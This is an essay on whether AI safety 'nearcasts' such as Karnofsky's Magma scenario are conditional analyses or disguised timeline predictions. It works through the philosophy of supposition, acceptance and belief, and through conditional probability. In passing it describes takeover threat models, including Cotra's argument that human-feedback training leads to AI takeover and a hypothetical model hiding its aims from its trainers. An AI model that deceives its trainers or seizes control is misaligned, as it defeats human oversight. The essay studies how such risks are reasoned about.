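# Are AI safety nearcasts conditional analyses or disguised timeline predictions?

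## What a nearcast is and what its first authors assumed

A nearcast is an analysis of strategic questions about transformative AI, on the assumption that such AI arrives in a world otherwise similar to the author's present. The questions are what a company should do when it thinks it is close to building such a system, how it could find out whether the system is safe, and whether it should release it. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in August 2022, and a few other AI risk researchers adopted it in the following months.

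A forecaster states how likely an event is, assuming only what he or she believes, whereas someone writing a nearcast treats a set of conditions as true and works out what follows from them. People easily confuse the two because many nearcasts assume that the AI arrives soon, and their authors tend to think early arrival quite possible.

Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future. He mainly had in mind what he called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), meaning systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The definition depends on an AI system's effects, so a system that passed every university exam but didn't change the pace of research would not count. Karnofsky expected so much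 from PASTA for an economic reason. He argued in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (January 2023) that if people could cheaply copy something with human-like research ability, progress would become explosive.

### The problem and the borrowed name

Karnofsky thought that transformative AI could make this the most important century in human history, and part of his job was to decide what to fund in light of that. This was difficult because an action that helps in one future can do harm in another. He cited two outlooks, which he called the "competition" frame and the "caution" frame. The concern in the competition frame is who builds transformative AI. In the caution frame, the race itself is the danger, and developers need to coordinate so that none of them feels forced to hurry. Helping a careful company pull ahead of its rivals therefore looks like a good use of money in the first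 frame and possibly a harmful one in the second.

To choose between such outlooks, a funder would want to know how serious the threat is from misaligned AI, meaning AI that forms dangerous goals its makers never intended. But the technology might be decades away, and nobody knew which methods would produce it, how much safety research would have grown by then, or how seriously people would take the risk. Karnofsky remarked in the January 2023 post that estimates of the danger ranged from about 1% to about 99%, and he did not find this surprising.

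He proposed first asking the narrower question of what people should do if the key events happen in a world relatively similar to today's. In one version of this assumption, he wrote, transformative AI comes soon and from methods like those AI companies already use. So "soon" is not strictly part of the definition, although the nearcast he went on to write assumes it. In 2023 he compared the method to asking which way a ship is pointing now before asking where it will end up.

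Karnofsky adapted the name in 2022 from the "now-cast" that FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's election statistics site, ran during the 2016 American presidential campaign. The site published the now-cast alongside two estimates for the actual vote on 8 November. 270toWin's *Electoral maps derived from FiveThirtyEight forecasts* gives the now-cast's question as "Who would win the election if it were held today". That question is easier to answer because the statistician need not guess what will happen before the vote, but it concerns an election that is not going to take place. *Going for the headlines*, by the University of Auckland statistician Thomas Lumley (2016), quotes Silver saying that his site did not usually write much about the now-cast, because the election was scheduled for November. Lumley quoted him because the magazine Salon had just used the now-cast's figure to announce that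 Silver's "election forecast" had Donald Trump winning. Silver's actual forecast at that point gave Trump 40.5%.

Economists also use the term nowcasting, for estimating current national output or inflation before the official figures come out. Their nowcasts concern a real quantity and assume nothing false. Karnofsky took his model from election nowcasts, whose answers hold only under a supposition. He thought that imagining transformative AI being developed today was "a bit much", so he supposed instead that it would be developed in a world otherwise like today's. This change affects how readers interpret the result. Everyone in July 2016 knew that the election was not being held that day, but readers in August 2022 could not tell from the date that Karnofsky's condition was only a supposition, because nobody knew when transformative AI would arrive.

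### The Magma scenario

Most of Karnofsky's scenario came from a report that his colleague Ajeya Cotra had published the month before. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes a fictional company, Magma, that trains a single AI model, Alex, to do scientific research. Cotra assumed, first, that companies race to train the most powerful models they can; second, that the training approach she called "human feedback on diverse tasks" keeps working as models grow and tasks get harder, until it produces a model that can advance science by itself; and third, that companies take only basic, obvious precautions against AI systems seizing control. If all three hold, she argued, a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not. She thought the assumption about training was plausible enough to be worth studying, and made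 the other two "not because I believe they are true" but because they gave a clear place to start.

Karnofsky kept the company, Magma, and the training method, but dropped the assumption of minimal precautions because he wanted to know what Magma could achieve if it tried.

- The analysis follows one AI project, Magma. He chose a single company for concreteness and said that he would make largely the same points about several.
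- Magma's leaders have good reason to believe that they can develop something like PASTA soon, "say, within a year". They have not already done so without noticing.
- The path to transformative AI is human feedback on diverse tasks. Put crudely, people give the model a thumbs up when they approve of what it has done and a thumbs down when they do not, over a very wide range of tasks, until it becomes good at earning approval.
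- Magma can afford some delay. It can deploy a system 6 to 24 months later than it otherwise would, for the sake of safety, without fearing that a competitor will release a similar and less safe system in the meantime. Perhaps it is well ahead in money, algorithms or talent, or perhaps its closest rivals are about as cautious as it is.
- Otherwise the world has changed little. There may be new model designs, but AI systems still learn by trial and error, and researchers still cannot say much about what goes on inside them. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy. It has not fully automated research, it gives nobody a decisive strategic advantage, and growth has not passed 30% a year, which Karnofsky put very roughly at ten times the present world rate.

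Magma's year starts when the story opens, and Karnofsky did not give a date for that. Cotra often pictured her scenario in the late 2020s. Karnofsky did point out that a barely changed world with transformative AI a year away implies a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from having limited effects to transforming the world within months. He named this as a key way reality would probably differ from his scenario.

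Under these conditions, Magma faces a risk whether or not it deploys its systems. If it deploys them, they may turn out to have goals that nobody intended and may find a way to disempower people, which Karnofsky called action risk. If it holds back, somebody less careful may deploy instead, which he called inaction risk. He used the scenario to work through the training, testing and security methods that might make Magma's systems safe enough to be useful, and then when to deploy them and for what. He meant to loosen the condition only after that, and ask how the advice should change if transformative AI took longer or came from other techniques.

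Both authors told their stories in the present tense, with fewer caveats than usual. Karnofsky warned readers that when he wrote "the alignment problem is difficult", he meant that it was difficult in the scenario he could most easily imagine, not that he knew it was difficult. (The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) He repeated the warning in his next post. Even so, readers need some effort to keep adding an unspoken "in this scenario" to many pages of plain declarative sentences.

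### Reasons for the method, and a reservation

Karnofsky called the benefits of nearcasting speculative. The most modest is that a nearcast gives people a starting point. Once they have an idea of the best actions in a world like the present one, they can ask how the future will differ and whether each difference changes the advice, without needing a view about dates.

His argument from high stakes does require some chance that transformative AI will arrive especially soon, though that chance can be quite low. He reasoned that worlds where it arrives that soon are the most likely to fit the nearcast's assumptions and also leave the least time to react, so thinking done beforehand is most valuable there.

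Karnofsky also hoped that analysts would learn from repeating the exercise. If they ask every so often what to do if transformative AI were imminent, they can see how their answers change as the world changes. He could easily imagine learning more this way than from endlessly refining advice for a best-guess future thirty years away. He wrote that this was not a great or even a good way to get feedback, but that any feedback was hard to get in this field. It also depends on someone returning to the same questions later and comparing the answers.

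His main reservation applied to all reasoning about hypothetical futures, so he did not think it counted against nearcasting compared with forecasting. People are arguably bad at this kind of reasoning, and most of humanity's impressive knowledge rests on observation and experiment. He expected nearcasts to be far less trustworthy than good natural science and expected any given one to look silly in some respects with hindsight. He still thought people did too little of this kind of reasoning. He found the evidence that people reason badly about the future weaker than its popularity suggests, partly because past futurists seldom attached probabilities to their predictions, as forecasters are now routinely advised to do. He also thought some features of the future are easier to foresee than others. For example, one can reasonably predict that the planet will warm over several decades without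 knowing whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now.

The climate comparison makes nearcasting look better grounded than it is. Climatologists can extrapolate from measured trends in greenhouse gas emissions, as Karnofsky noted in 2021, while nearcasters have no such data to help them judge which parts of a story are robust and which are incidental. Karnofsky conceded that he had no well-grounded way of making that judgement.

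### What the authors expected

Both authors had published probabilities, so we can compare what they assumed with what they believed. Karnofsky's timeline, his probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives, comes from his 2021 series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes. He gave a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He presented these as forecasts and said that they relied more on intuition and guesswork than election forecasts do. They agreed closely with a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. He was not much reassured by this, because the researchers' median date had moved by almost eighty years when the same survey worded the question differently.

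Cotra wrote in the scenario itself that it implied shorter timelines and a sharper takeoff than her median views, and was "not my mainline picture" of how transformative AI would come about. She expected slower progress, with several specialised models sharing the work and companies improving them over many years of use. She put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%. She chose the faster scenario partly because other people believed it. She had spoken to machine-learning researchers who thought it much likelier than she did but worried less about takeover, and she wanted to argue with them from their own assumptions.

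In January 2023 Karnofsky was still citing a better than 10% chance that very powerful AI would arrive within fifteen years or so. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* added that arrival within ten years or less did not seem "out of the question", citing Cotra's estimate of 15% by 2030 and an expert survey that he read as implying more than 10% by 2028. The post's layout made his distinction easy to miss, because he put his background assumptions in boxes that readers had to click to open. One box was headed "we'll soon develop very powerful AI systems", but the text inside called this development more likely than not this century. A separate box contained the nearcasting assumption that the world would be similar to today's. Readers who left the boxes shut saw a flat prediction of early arrival, although Karnofsky had put the odds at somewhat better than one in ten.

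The clearest statement of the difference comes near the end of his post on how Magma might align its systems. Returning to the question of how hard the alignment problem will be, he observed that even the "easier" version, "conditional on a nearcast rather than a forecast", is far from easy. The full question covers every date and every route by which transformative AI might arrive. Write T for an AI takeover and N for the conditions of the nearcast, and the relation between the two questions is

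P(T) = P(T | N) × P(N) + P(T | not N) × P(not N).

Karnofsky's analysis of Magma concerns P(T | N), the chance of takeover given the scenario. His timeline is relevant to P(N), the chance of the scenario itself, but only loosely, because N includes a company, a training method and a largely unchanged world as well as a date. Two readers who put P(N) at 2% and 60% can accept every line of the analysis and still disagree about how much the scenario contributes to the total chance of takeover.

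Later in 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland and a co-author adopted the Magma conditions and reworked Karnofsky's plan for the company. They left the likelihood of those conditions for further research. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used Magma again in a 2023 talk, *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*. The talk drew heavily on Karnofsky and focused on the one or two years in which AI would go from "not very important" to upending the economy.

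## Assuming, accepting and believing that transformative AI is near

In ordinary English, a person who "assumes" that transformative AI will arrive within two years may be supposing it for the sake of argument, accepting it as a basis for plans, or believing it. Philosophers separate these attitudes, and their distinctions explain how Cotra could write a long scenario about something she thought unlikely without contradicting herself.

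To suppose a claim is to take it as a starting point and see what follows. Sanders (2019), in *Commitments of Rationality*, describes supposition as tentative and sometimes only momentary. For example, to derive a contradiction, a student may suppose that the square root of two is a fraction. She may know all along that it isn't one, and nothing she does after the proof depends on the supposition.

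To believe a claim is to take it to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Belief comes in degrees, which credences express as probabilities. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, William Alston writes that someone who believes a claim will tend to say yes when asked about it, feel that it is so when she considers it, reason from it, act in ways that suit it, and be surprised if she learns that it is false. He adds that nobody can believe something just by deciding to. A bribe might get someone to say that AI will transform the world next year without making her believe it.

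Acceptance, by contrast, is voluntary. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) describes belief as a passive feeling and acceptance as a policy. On Cohen's definition, which Alston quotes, to accept a claim is to adopt a policy of reasoning from it in a given setting, even if it does not feel true. Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. A juror who feels sure of a man's guilt because of something the judge has told her to disregard, for example, can still reason from his innocence and vote to acquit.

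Alston uses "accept" more narrowly than most. For him, accepting a claim means regarding it as true, so someone who adopts a working hypothesis only to guide action has not accepted it. His example is the captain of a defensive football team who must line up his players before he knows what the other side will do. The captain can accept that the fullback will run through the middle, or just assume it for that one play. By Alston's standard, most people who plan around a nearcast are only assuming it. Michael Bratman uses the word more broadly, in a way that suits planning better. In his sense, a planner accepts a claim by treating it as true for the purpose of planning, whatever she believes.

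### A builder's budget and a two-year plan

According to Muñoz (2017), there is a familiar, though only "alleged", requirement that people believe whatever they take for granted when they reason about what to do. Bratman (1992) argued against it in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*. He held that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, and that such acceptance is neither belief nor mere supposition or pretence.

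One of his examples, quoted in full in Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, concerns a man planning a large construction project. He has to decide now whether to do all the work at once or in two stages, and he isn't sure he can afford to do it all at once. The carpenter, the plumber and the other contractors can give him only a range of likely costs. He takes it for granted that each will charge the top of the range, adds up the total and checks whether he has the money. But if someone offered him a bet on the actual total, won by the closest guess, he would reason differently.

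Suppose a man is hiring three contractors, and each quotes between $20,000 and $30,000. He budgets $90,000, but might bet that the total will be $75,000. He probably thinks it quite unlikely that all three will charge the maximum, so he is budgeting on an assumption he expects to be false. He can do this without being confused about the cost because he uses $90,000 to plan and $75,000 to predict.

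A safety team at an AI company can accept a date for planning without believing it. Suppose its members think there is a 15% chance that transformative AI will arrive within two years, but plan for two years anyway. They schedule their tests for dangerous capabilities to be ready in eighteen months, turn down a research project that would take five years, and settle who would have the authority to delay a release. If the finance director then asks them when revenue from such a system is likely to start, they should base their answer on the 15% estimate, not on the plan.

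Some of Bratman's grounds for accepting what one does not believe fit the team well. One is that some errors can do more harm than others. If AI arrives in two years and the team has prepared for twenty, it has nothing ready, whereas the opposite mistake wastes some work. How high the credence must be to justify that waste depends on the planning threshold. Another ground is cooperation, because ten people can fit their work together more easily around one date than around ten probability distributions. Bratman opens the essay (reprinted in Bratman 1999) by describing people as agents with limited resources who need to coordinate with one another and with themselves over time.

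He also thought that some assumptions are needed before planning can start at all. A soldier in a war zone writes in a letter one morning that he doubts he will live through the day, then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will. Unlike the builder, who assumes something worse than he expects, the soldier assumes something better, because a plan for the day is of no use to him if he dies. Karnofsky's scenario contains both sorts of assumption, so it is not purely a worst case. Assuming that transformative AI is near resembles the builder's assumption of high costs. Assuming that Magma can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months is closer to the soldier's assumption that he will survive, since a company that could not delay at all would have much less to decide.

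Context also limits what a person may accept. In another of Bratman's cases, a man's close friend is accused of a terrible crime. The evidence is strong, but the friend insists he is innocent. Loyalty may justify taking his innocence for granted when planning a dinner party, but not when serving on a jury. When someone asks the safety team how likely transformative AI is to arrive early, the team, like a juror, has to set aside its planning assumption and answer from the evidence.

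Paglieri doubts that acceptance, as Bratman describes it, is a basic attitude. He argues that the builder believes the costs could reach the top of the range, believes that this would ruin him, and wants to avoid ruin. These beliefs and goals already explain what he does, so there is no need to add that he "accepts" the high figure. Paglieri may be right, but the distinction that matters for nearcasts still holds on his account. The safety team can believe that early arrival is possible, and badly want not to be caught unprepared, without believing that early arrival will happen.

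Paglieri does treat acceptance as a basic attitude distinct from belief, but he holds that it is always conditional, even when nobody states the condition. To accept a claim is to be ready to act on it if certain circumstances hold, and anyone who endorses it unconditionally believes it. The safety team should therefore be able to say when its assumption applies, for example when setting its own research priorities, and when it does not. If its members cannot think of any situation in which they would stop assuming that transformative AI will arrive early, then on Paglieri's view they believe it will.

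### Conditional and unconditional probability

A planner accepts the conditions of a nearcast, but whoever writes it need only suppose them. In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described how two people who doubt that something will happen can still argue about whether something else will happen if it does. They add the doubtful claim hypothetically to what they know and argue from there. Robert Stalnaker described the procedure more exactly in 1968, and Paglieri quotes both philosophers. In Stalnaker's version, a person adds the "if" clause to their beliefs, adjusts their other beliefs as far as consistency requires, and then considers whether the consequence is true.

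Karnofsky's nearcast follows this procedure quite closely. He let the scenario include the fast takeoff that its other conditions implied, which is the kind of adjustment Stalnaker describes. This step is easy to skip, but an author who skips it describes a world that could not exist.

The procedure yields a conditional probability. Let N again stand for the conditions of the nearcast, and let C be any catastrophe, including a takeover by misaligned AI. As in the earlier formula for takeover, the overall risk of C is the average of P(C | N) and P(C | not N), each weighted by how likely its condition is.

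Suppose that the risk is 0.5 if the conditions hold and 0.2 if they don't. These numbers are invented. A reader who thinks the conditions unlikely, with P(N) = 0.1, gets

P(C) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23.

A reader who puts P(N) at 0.6 gets

P(C) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38.

The two readers both accept the nearcast's figure of 0.5, but they disagree about the overall risk by 15 percentage points and about which scenarios most of it comes from. For the sceptical reader, the nearcast's world contributes 0.05 of the 0.23, a little over a fifth. For the other, it contributes 0.30 of the 0.38, nearly four fifths. So the sceptic can agree with the nearcast and still want most safety work to address other scenarios.

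Reading the nearcast's 0.5 as the overall risk in effect sets P(N) to 1. For the sceptical reader, this more than doubles the true figure.

A subtler mistake is to treat "if N, then C" as a plain statement about the world, true whenever N does not happen or C does. In the example, the probability of that statement is 1 − P(N) × 0.5, which is 0.95 for the sceptical reader and 0.70 for the other. This reading absurdly makes a nearcast predicting catastrophe more credible the less one believes in its conditions. A cleverer translation would not help either. Paglieri cites results by the philosopher David Lewis showing that, trivial cases aside, the probability of a conditional statement cannot always equal the conditional probability. The nearcast's author is better described as holding a conditional belief, a readiness to have a certain credence in catastrophe on coming to believe N, much like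 a bet that both sides call off if N does not happen.

The same news can change both P(N) and P(C | N). If a company reported that its latest system had completed months of research unaided and hidden its aims from its trainers while doing so, the report would raise both the probability of early arrival and the probability of catastrophe given early arrival. An author who revises a nearcast after such news has not necessarily confused the two probabilities.

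### Telling a nearcast from a disguised prediction

If a nearcast's claims concern only P(C | N), they should still hold when P(N) changes. One test is to ask its author whether she would withdraw the analysis if early arrival came to look unlikely. Because of the complication just described, the question has to isolate the date. For example, she might imagine a long shortage of computer chips that delays transformative AI by twenty years and reveals nothing about how AI systems form goals. If she would then call her reasoning mistaken, she had been relying on the date. She had not if she would only call it less urgent and move on, since it is sensible to lose interest in an improbable scenario. Karnofsky's case for nearcasting does need some chance of especially early arrival, but that concerns whether the work is worth doing.

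A reader who cannot question the author can look for conclusions stated without an "if". An analysis of P(C | N) can support a conditional conclusion, such as "If Magma deploys this system, it will probably lose control of it". An unconditional one, such as "AI companies will probably lose control of their systems", also requires some view of P(N) and of the risk outside the scenario. Since nearcasts often leave the "if" unstated, the fair test is whether a conclusion still makes sense with "in this scenario" added.

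A recommendation such as "Companies should start testing for deception now" is advice for the real world, and adding "in this scenario" would make it useless. The advice depends on early arrival being likely enough to justify the effort, but it doesn't predict early arrival. A nearcast that ends with advice therefore relies on some claim about P(N), usually unstated and fairly weak. I would not call that a disguised prediction, though an author who gives such advice can no longer say that her timeline is irrelevant.

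A late arrival also distinguishes a nearcast from a forecast. If transformative AI appears in 2060, a forecaster who said it would come by 2030 was wrong, but a nearcast set around 2030 remains untested. Likewise, a team that makes a two-year plan, sees no transformative AI and then makes another two-year plan has not made two failed predictions. For the same reason, an author who escapes blame when AI comes late earns no credit for foresight when it comes early. The analysis can still fail in other ways. The conditions might hold but events take a different course, or experiments might show that the training method does not produce the goals described in the scenario. If an author dismisses every such result because the scenario "was only hypothetical", the nearcast no longer makes any claim that evidence could count against.

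Cotra is the clearest case of an author who thought her conditions unlikely. When she published her scenario, she said it was not her mainline picture, so a low P(N) was no reason for her to withdraw it. But careless wording can turn a text into a prediction that its author does not believe. The heading about very powerful AI coming "soon" in Karnofsky's 2023 post had no "if" in it, although his own odds on early arrival were modest.

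An author who is nearly certain of N presents the opposite difficulty. With P(N) = 0.95, the overall risk in the example is 0.485, so close to the nearcast's 0.5 that dropping the "if" makes almost no difference to her. It may make the estimate much less useful to her readers, few of whom share her 0.95. Alston sees no point in saying that someone who firmly believes a claim also accepts it, since belief already gives her everything that acceptance would. By that standard, her "assumption" is just her opinion. Cohen would disagree. As Soter explains in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Cohen counts every premise a person uses in practical reasoning as something she accepts, whether or not she believes it, while Bratman reserves a special role for acceptance where it departs from belief. The disagreement matters less for nearcasts than it may seem, because a reader can still combine the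 author's estimate of P(C | N) with a different timeline. Her nearcast is sound so long as its steps do not rely on her certainty, even if she makes a prediction elsewhere on the same page.

Authors who state no credence at all are the hardest to place. Lifland and his co-author came close to this when they reworked Karnofsky's plan for Magma and left the likelihood of its conditions for further research. Omitting a credence isn't necessarily evasive, because a purely conditional analysis needs no value for P(N), just as a chemist can describe what happens when two substances mix without saying how often anyone mixes them. But a reader who wants to know the overall risk gets very little help. Even if she knew both conditional probabilities in the example, she could say only that the risk lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and a nearcast normally supplies just one of them.

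Silence can also mislead because of a rule of conversation that Alston borrows from the philosopher Paul Grice: don't make a weaker statement than you are prepared to make. A husband who says "I believe the faucet is leaking" leaves his wife thinking that he hasn't checked, although he hasn't said so. Similarly, someone who writes fifty pages about AI arriving in two years leaves readers thinking that she expects it. She could cancel that impression by stating her credence in one sentence. If she doesn't, the wording of her conclusions is the best evidence available of what she believes, and if they include urgent advice, readers can reasonably infer that she doesn't think the probability of N is negligible.

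### When acceptance lasts for years

People can assume high costs when drawing up a budget without believing that costs will be high. But a safety team may spend five years planning around the early arrival of transformative AI, hiring on that basis and discussing little else. The objection is that by then the team believes in early arrival, whatever it tells forecasters.

Some theories of belief support this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traditional dispositionalists hold that believing a claim means having certain behavioural dispositions, which might be summed up as a disposition to act as though the claim is true. If acting that way amounts to belief, acceptance that lasts long enough seems no different from belief.

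The answer depends on how much of a person's behaviour one counts. For a dispositionalist, belief depends on how someone is disposed to act overall, and planning is only part of that. Members of the team may take out thirty-year mortgages, save for retirement and refuse to bet at even odds on transformative AI arriving within two years. Bratman's builder similarly shows what he believes by betting on a figure he would not budget with. Acting on an assumption for years need not produce belief either. The encyclopedia mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps the opinion to himself, and he could act like a supporter for years without coming to support them.

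Soter adds a psychological difference. On her account, people who accept a claim against their own beliefs must repeatedly make an effort to stop those beliefs from having their usual effects and to reason from the claim instead. A believer and a perfectly successful accepter might reason and behave identically, but the believer would do so by default and the accepter deliberately. When accepters are tired or distracted, they should tend to slip back into what they really believe. So a safety team that has merely accepted a two-year date should sometimes catch itself making five-year plans. If it never does, and nobody on it needs any effort to reason from the two-year date, the critic's suspicion looks much better founded.

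This reply shows that long acceptance differs from belief, but acceptance can still lead to belief, as the philosophers who draw the distinction admit. Alston says that people who accept a religion may come to believe it as they become more involved in it. According to Soter, acceptance could have this effect by changing what people pay attention to and what evidence they collect, so that after some years someone who accepts a claim may have different evidence from everyone else. A team planning for transformative AI to arrive early will naturally read more about rapid progress than about obstacles. Its credence in early arrival could then rise through ordinary reasoning from a lopsided sample, which is separate from the effect found in experiments where imagining an event made it seem more likely.

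How far this happens to AI safety teams is unknown. Soter extends to beliefs, by analogy, research on how people suppress emotions, such as by keeping a straight face at something disgusting. She suggests that acceptance is easier to keep up within narrow limits, as when a defence lawyer takes a client's innocence for granted in the courtroom but not at brunch with friends. A safety researcher whose friends all work on the same problem lacks that separation between work and social life. If she wrote down her credence that transformative AI is near, and her reasons for it, before planning began, she could at least check later how far it had moved and whether new evidence accounted for the change.

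## Early arrival and a world like today's are two different assumptions

In the Magma scenario, transformative AI arrives soon, in a world that has changed little. Karnofsky's definition of nearcasting requires only that the world be similar to today's.

Karnofsky's wording varied, which may explain some of the confusion. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), the post after the one that introduced the term, placed the key events "very soon, and/or in a world that is otherwise very similar to today's". The "and/or" lets an author assume early arrival alone, even in a world that has changed a great deal. By January 2023, in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, he had returned to assuming a similar world and treated the chance of arrival within ten years as a "bonus" reason for doing the exercise.

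The two assumptions tend to go together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to arrival within five years. If that happens, she thinks, there is a 40% chance that the world will still resemble today's at the time. For later arrival she puts that chance at only 5%. The numbers are invented, but they give

P(early and similar) = 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

P(late and similar) = 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04.

So she gives 12% to a similar world whenever the AI arrives, and two thirds of that comes from early arrival. An author who assumes only similarity will therefore mostly be writing about early arrival, even if she never mentions a date. Readers who take "similar" to mean "soon" have made a decent guess about which worlds she has in mind. But they would be wrong to take the 20% for early arrival as the probability of the nearcast, because early arrival in a world like today's has a probability of 8%.

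### Four combinations of date and method

Even if transformative AI comes soon and by current methods, as Karnofsky's nearcast assumes, the world might not stay similar to today's. For example, governments could take over the leading AI companies next year, and then no one would be in a position to follow Karnofsky's advice to a company's leaders.

Transformative AI could also come soon through a new method. If a small group discovered next year how to train a model without human ratings and with a hundredth of the usual computing power, the laws, the rival companies and the few people working on safety would be much as they are now. Advice about warning governments would still apply, but advice about rating a model's answers would be useless. Magma might also lose its ability to wait 6 to 24 months, because many more groups could afford the cheaper method.

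Late arrival by current methods is easier to overlook. Suppose an international ban on large training runs lasts until 2050, after which companies resume using the same techniques. By then there would probably be experienced regulators and a generation of safety researchers, so the nearcast's technical assumptions would fit better than its political ones. But if the ban had also held back safety research and everyone had lost interest, the world of 2050 might resemble today's in the ways that matter for Magma. The nearcast would then apply almost unchanged, even though arrival was more than twenty years away.

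The nearcast is least useful as a guide in the remaining case, late arrival by new methods. Karnofsky meant it to serve there only as a starting point to compare with a less familiar future.

These cases also show that "similar to today's" combines claims about training methods, politics, competitors and the state of safety research, and any of these can be false while the others are true. An author who says only that the world in her scenario is similar to today's hasn't told readers which of these claims her conclusions depend on.

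### The present keeps moving

"Today" in a nearcast means the day the author wrote it. Karnofsky published his first nearcasts in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, he used a system that handles customer service as his example of AI close to what existed then, and he placed systems that write AI research papers almost by themselves in the hypothetical future. An author starting from 2026 would have to separate present systems from future ones differently.

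"Current methods" have changed too, so a nearcast from 2022 and one from 2026 can both assume them and be assuming different methods. Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) describes the most capable models of the time as having had a great deal of generative pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting text, and very little reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. He wrote that training a model on the outcomes of long tasks was still unwieldy, and guessed that companies would do more of it. Reinforcement learning has indeed become a much larger part of how companies train their leading systems since OpenAI introduced its o1 model in late 2024.

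Readers can miss the change when a plan reuses a name. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a later plan for a responsible AI developer, calls the company Magma, as Karnofsky's posts do, and gives it the sole objective of minimising risks on the scale of a takeover by AI or by humans. Readers who remember those posts might assume that his conditions about training methods and time to spare still apply, but a plan for a different "today" needs its own conditions.

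Forecasters have reason to keep up with events because a forecast is a claim about the actual future. In *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo (2026) wrote that his group, AI Futures, tentatively planned to revise its estimates of timelines and takeoff speeds every quarter while it worked on its next big scenario. Events don't falsify a nearcast in the same way, because its claims are conditional. Those claims may still be sound, but by 2026 the world that Karnofsky described in 2022 was partly a past that hadn't happened. If transformative AI arrived in 2027, it would have come soon, but the world might no longer have been similar to that of August 2022.

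### Two ways to reason from early arrival

An author who supposes that transformative AI arrives early must decide what else to keep fixed. Philosophers often introduce this problem with President Kennedy's assassination. Nearly everyone accepts that if Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did, since Kennedy was certainly killed. Far fewer people accept that if Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have. People judge the first claim by keeping the evidence that Kennedy was shot and looking for another explanation of it. They judge the second by removing Oswald's act, leaving the rest of the world as it was, and working out what would have happened.

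The two kinds of reasoning correspond to two ways of changing probabilities. In conditioning, a person discards every world in which the supposition is false and scales up the others in proportion. This makes anything that would be evidence for the supposition more probable. In imaging, which David Lewis described in 1976, a person takes each world where the supposition is false and moves its probability to the most similar world where the supposition is true. This changes only what has to change to make the supposition true.

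The forecaster from the earlier example can use either method on early arrival. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a leading AI company is sitting on an unpublished discovery that makes training far more efficient. With such a discovery, she gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving within five years. Without it, she gives 10%. Her overall probability of early arrival is again 20%:

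0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20.

If she conditions on early arrival, the chance that there was a secret discovery is 0.12 / 0.20, or 60%. Early arrival is evidence of a discovery because it would be unlikely without one. If she images on early arrival, she considers the smallest change to each world that would make the AI come early. If she judges that worlds without a discovery need only luckier ordinary progress, they remain worlds without a discovery, and the chance of a discovery stays at 20%.

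The difference affects what Magma ought to do. Say that a competitor is less than a year behind in 20% of the worlds where the leader has a secret discovery, and in 80% of those where everybody uses published methods, whenever the AI arrives. Conditioning gives

0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.44,

and imaging gives

0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.68.

If the forecaster conditions, Magma can probably afford to wait a year for the sake of safety. If she images, it probably can't.

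Building a nearcast resembles imaging. Karnofsky started from the world he knew, assumed transformative AI was a year away, and changed as little else as he could, without first asking what must have happened to bring the AI so close. But he went further than imaging by stipulating answers to many uncertain questions. Ruling out a secret discovery in this way raises the chance of a close competitor to 80%, higher than under either of the other methods.

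| How the forecaster treats early arrival | Chance of a secret discovery | Chance of a competitor less than a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 60% | 44% |
| Imaging | 20% | 68% |
| Conditioning, with a discovery ruled out | 0% | 80% |

Ordinary conditional probability still works for nearcasts because, as in the last row, an author who lists everything she is holding fixed is conditioning on a longer description than "transformative AI arrives early". In the example, that description has a probability of 8%, compared with 20% for early arrival. Her results apply only to that 8%, and a reader who applies them to all early arrivals will think competitors are closer than is justified.

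Imaging also has a weakness, because somebody has to decide which worlds are most similar. The forecaster assumed that a luckier run of ordinary progress was the smallest change that would bring transformative AI forward. A critic could say that one clever discovery is a smaller change than five years of unbroken luck. On that view, nearly all the probability moves to worlds with a discovery, and the chance of a discovery rises to 92%. Anyone who writes a nearcast also chooses what counts as a small change, usually without saying so.

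Conditioning is the better guide for most planners. A safety team preparing for early arrival would learn that it is happening rather than cause it, so the team should expect whatever tends to accompany it. Imaging suits someone who could cause early arrival, such as a government deciding whether to fund an enormous training run, because funding the run would not make it more likely that a secret discovery had already happened. Before relying on a nearcast for early arrival in general, a planner should therefore ask what else would probably be true if transformative AI were a year away.

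### The fast takeoff that follows

The world will probably have changed by the time transformative AI arrives. If an author starts from today's world and assumes transformative AI is a year away, all the changes leading up to it have to happen within that year. Karnofsky admitted that his conditions implied this kind of fast takeoff. He expected the real transition to be much faster than the vast majority of people imagine, but not quite that fast.

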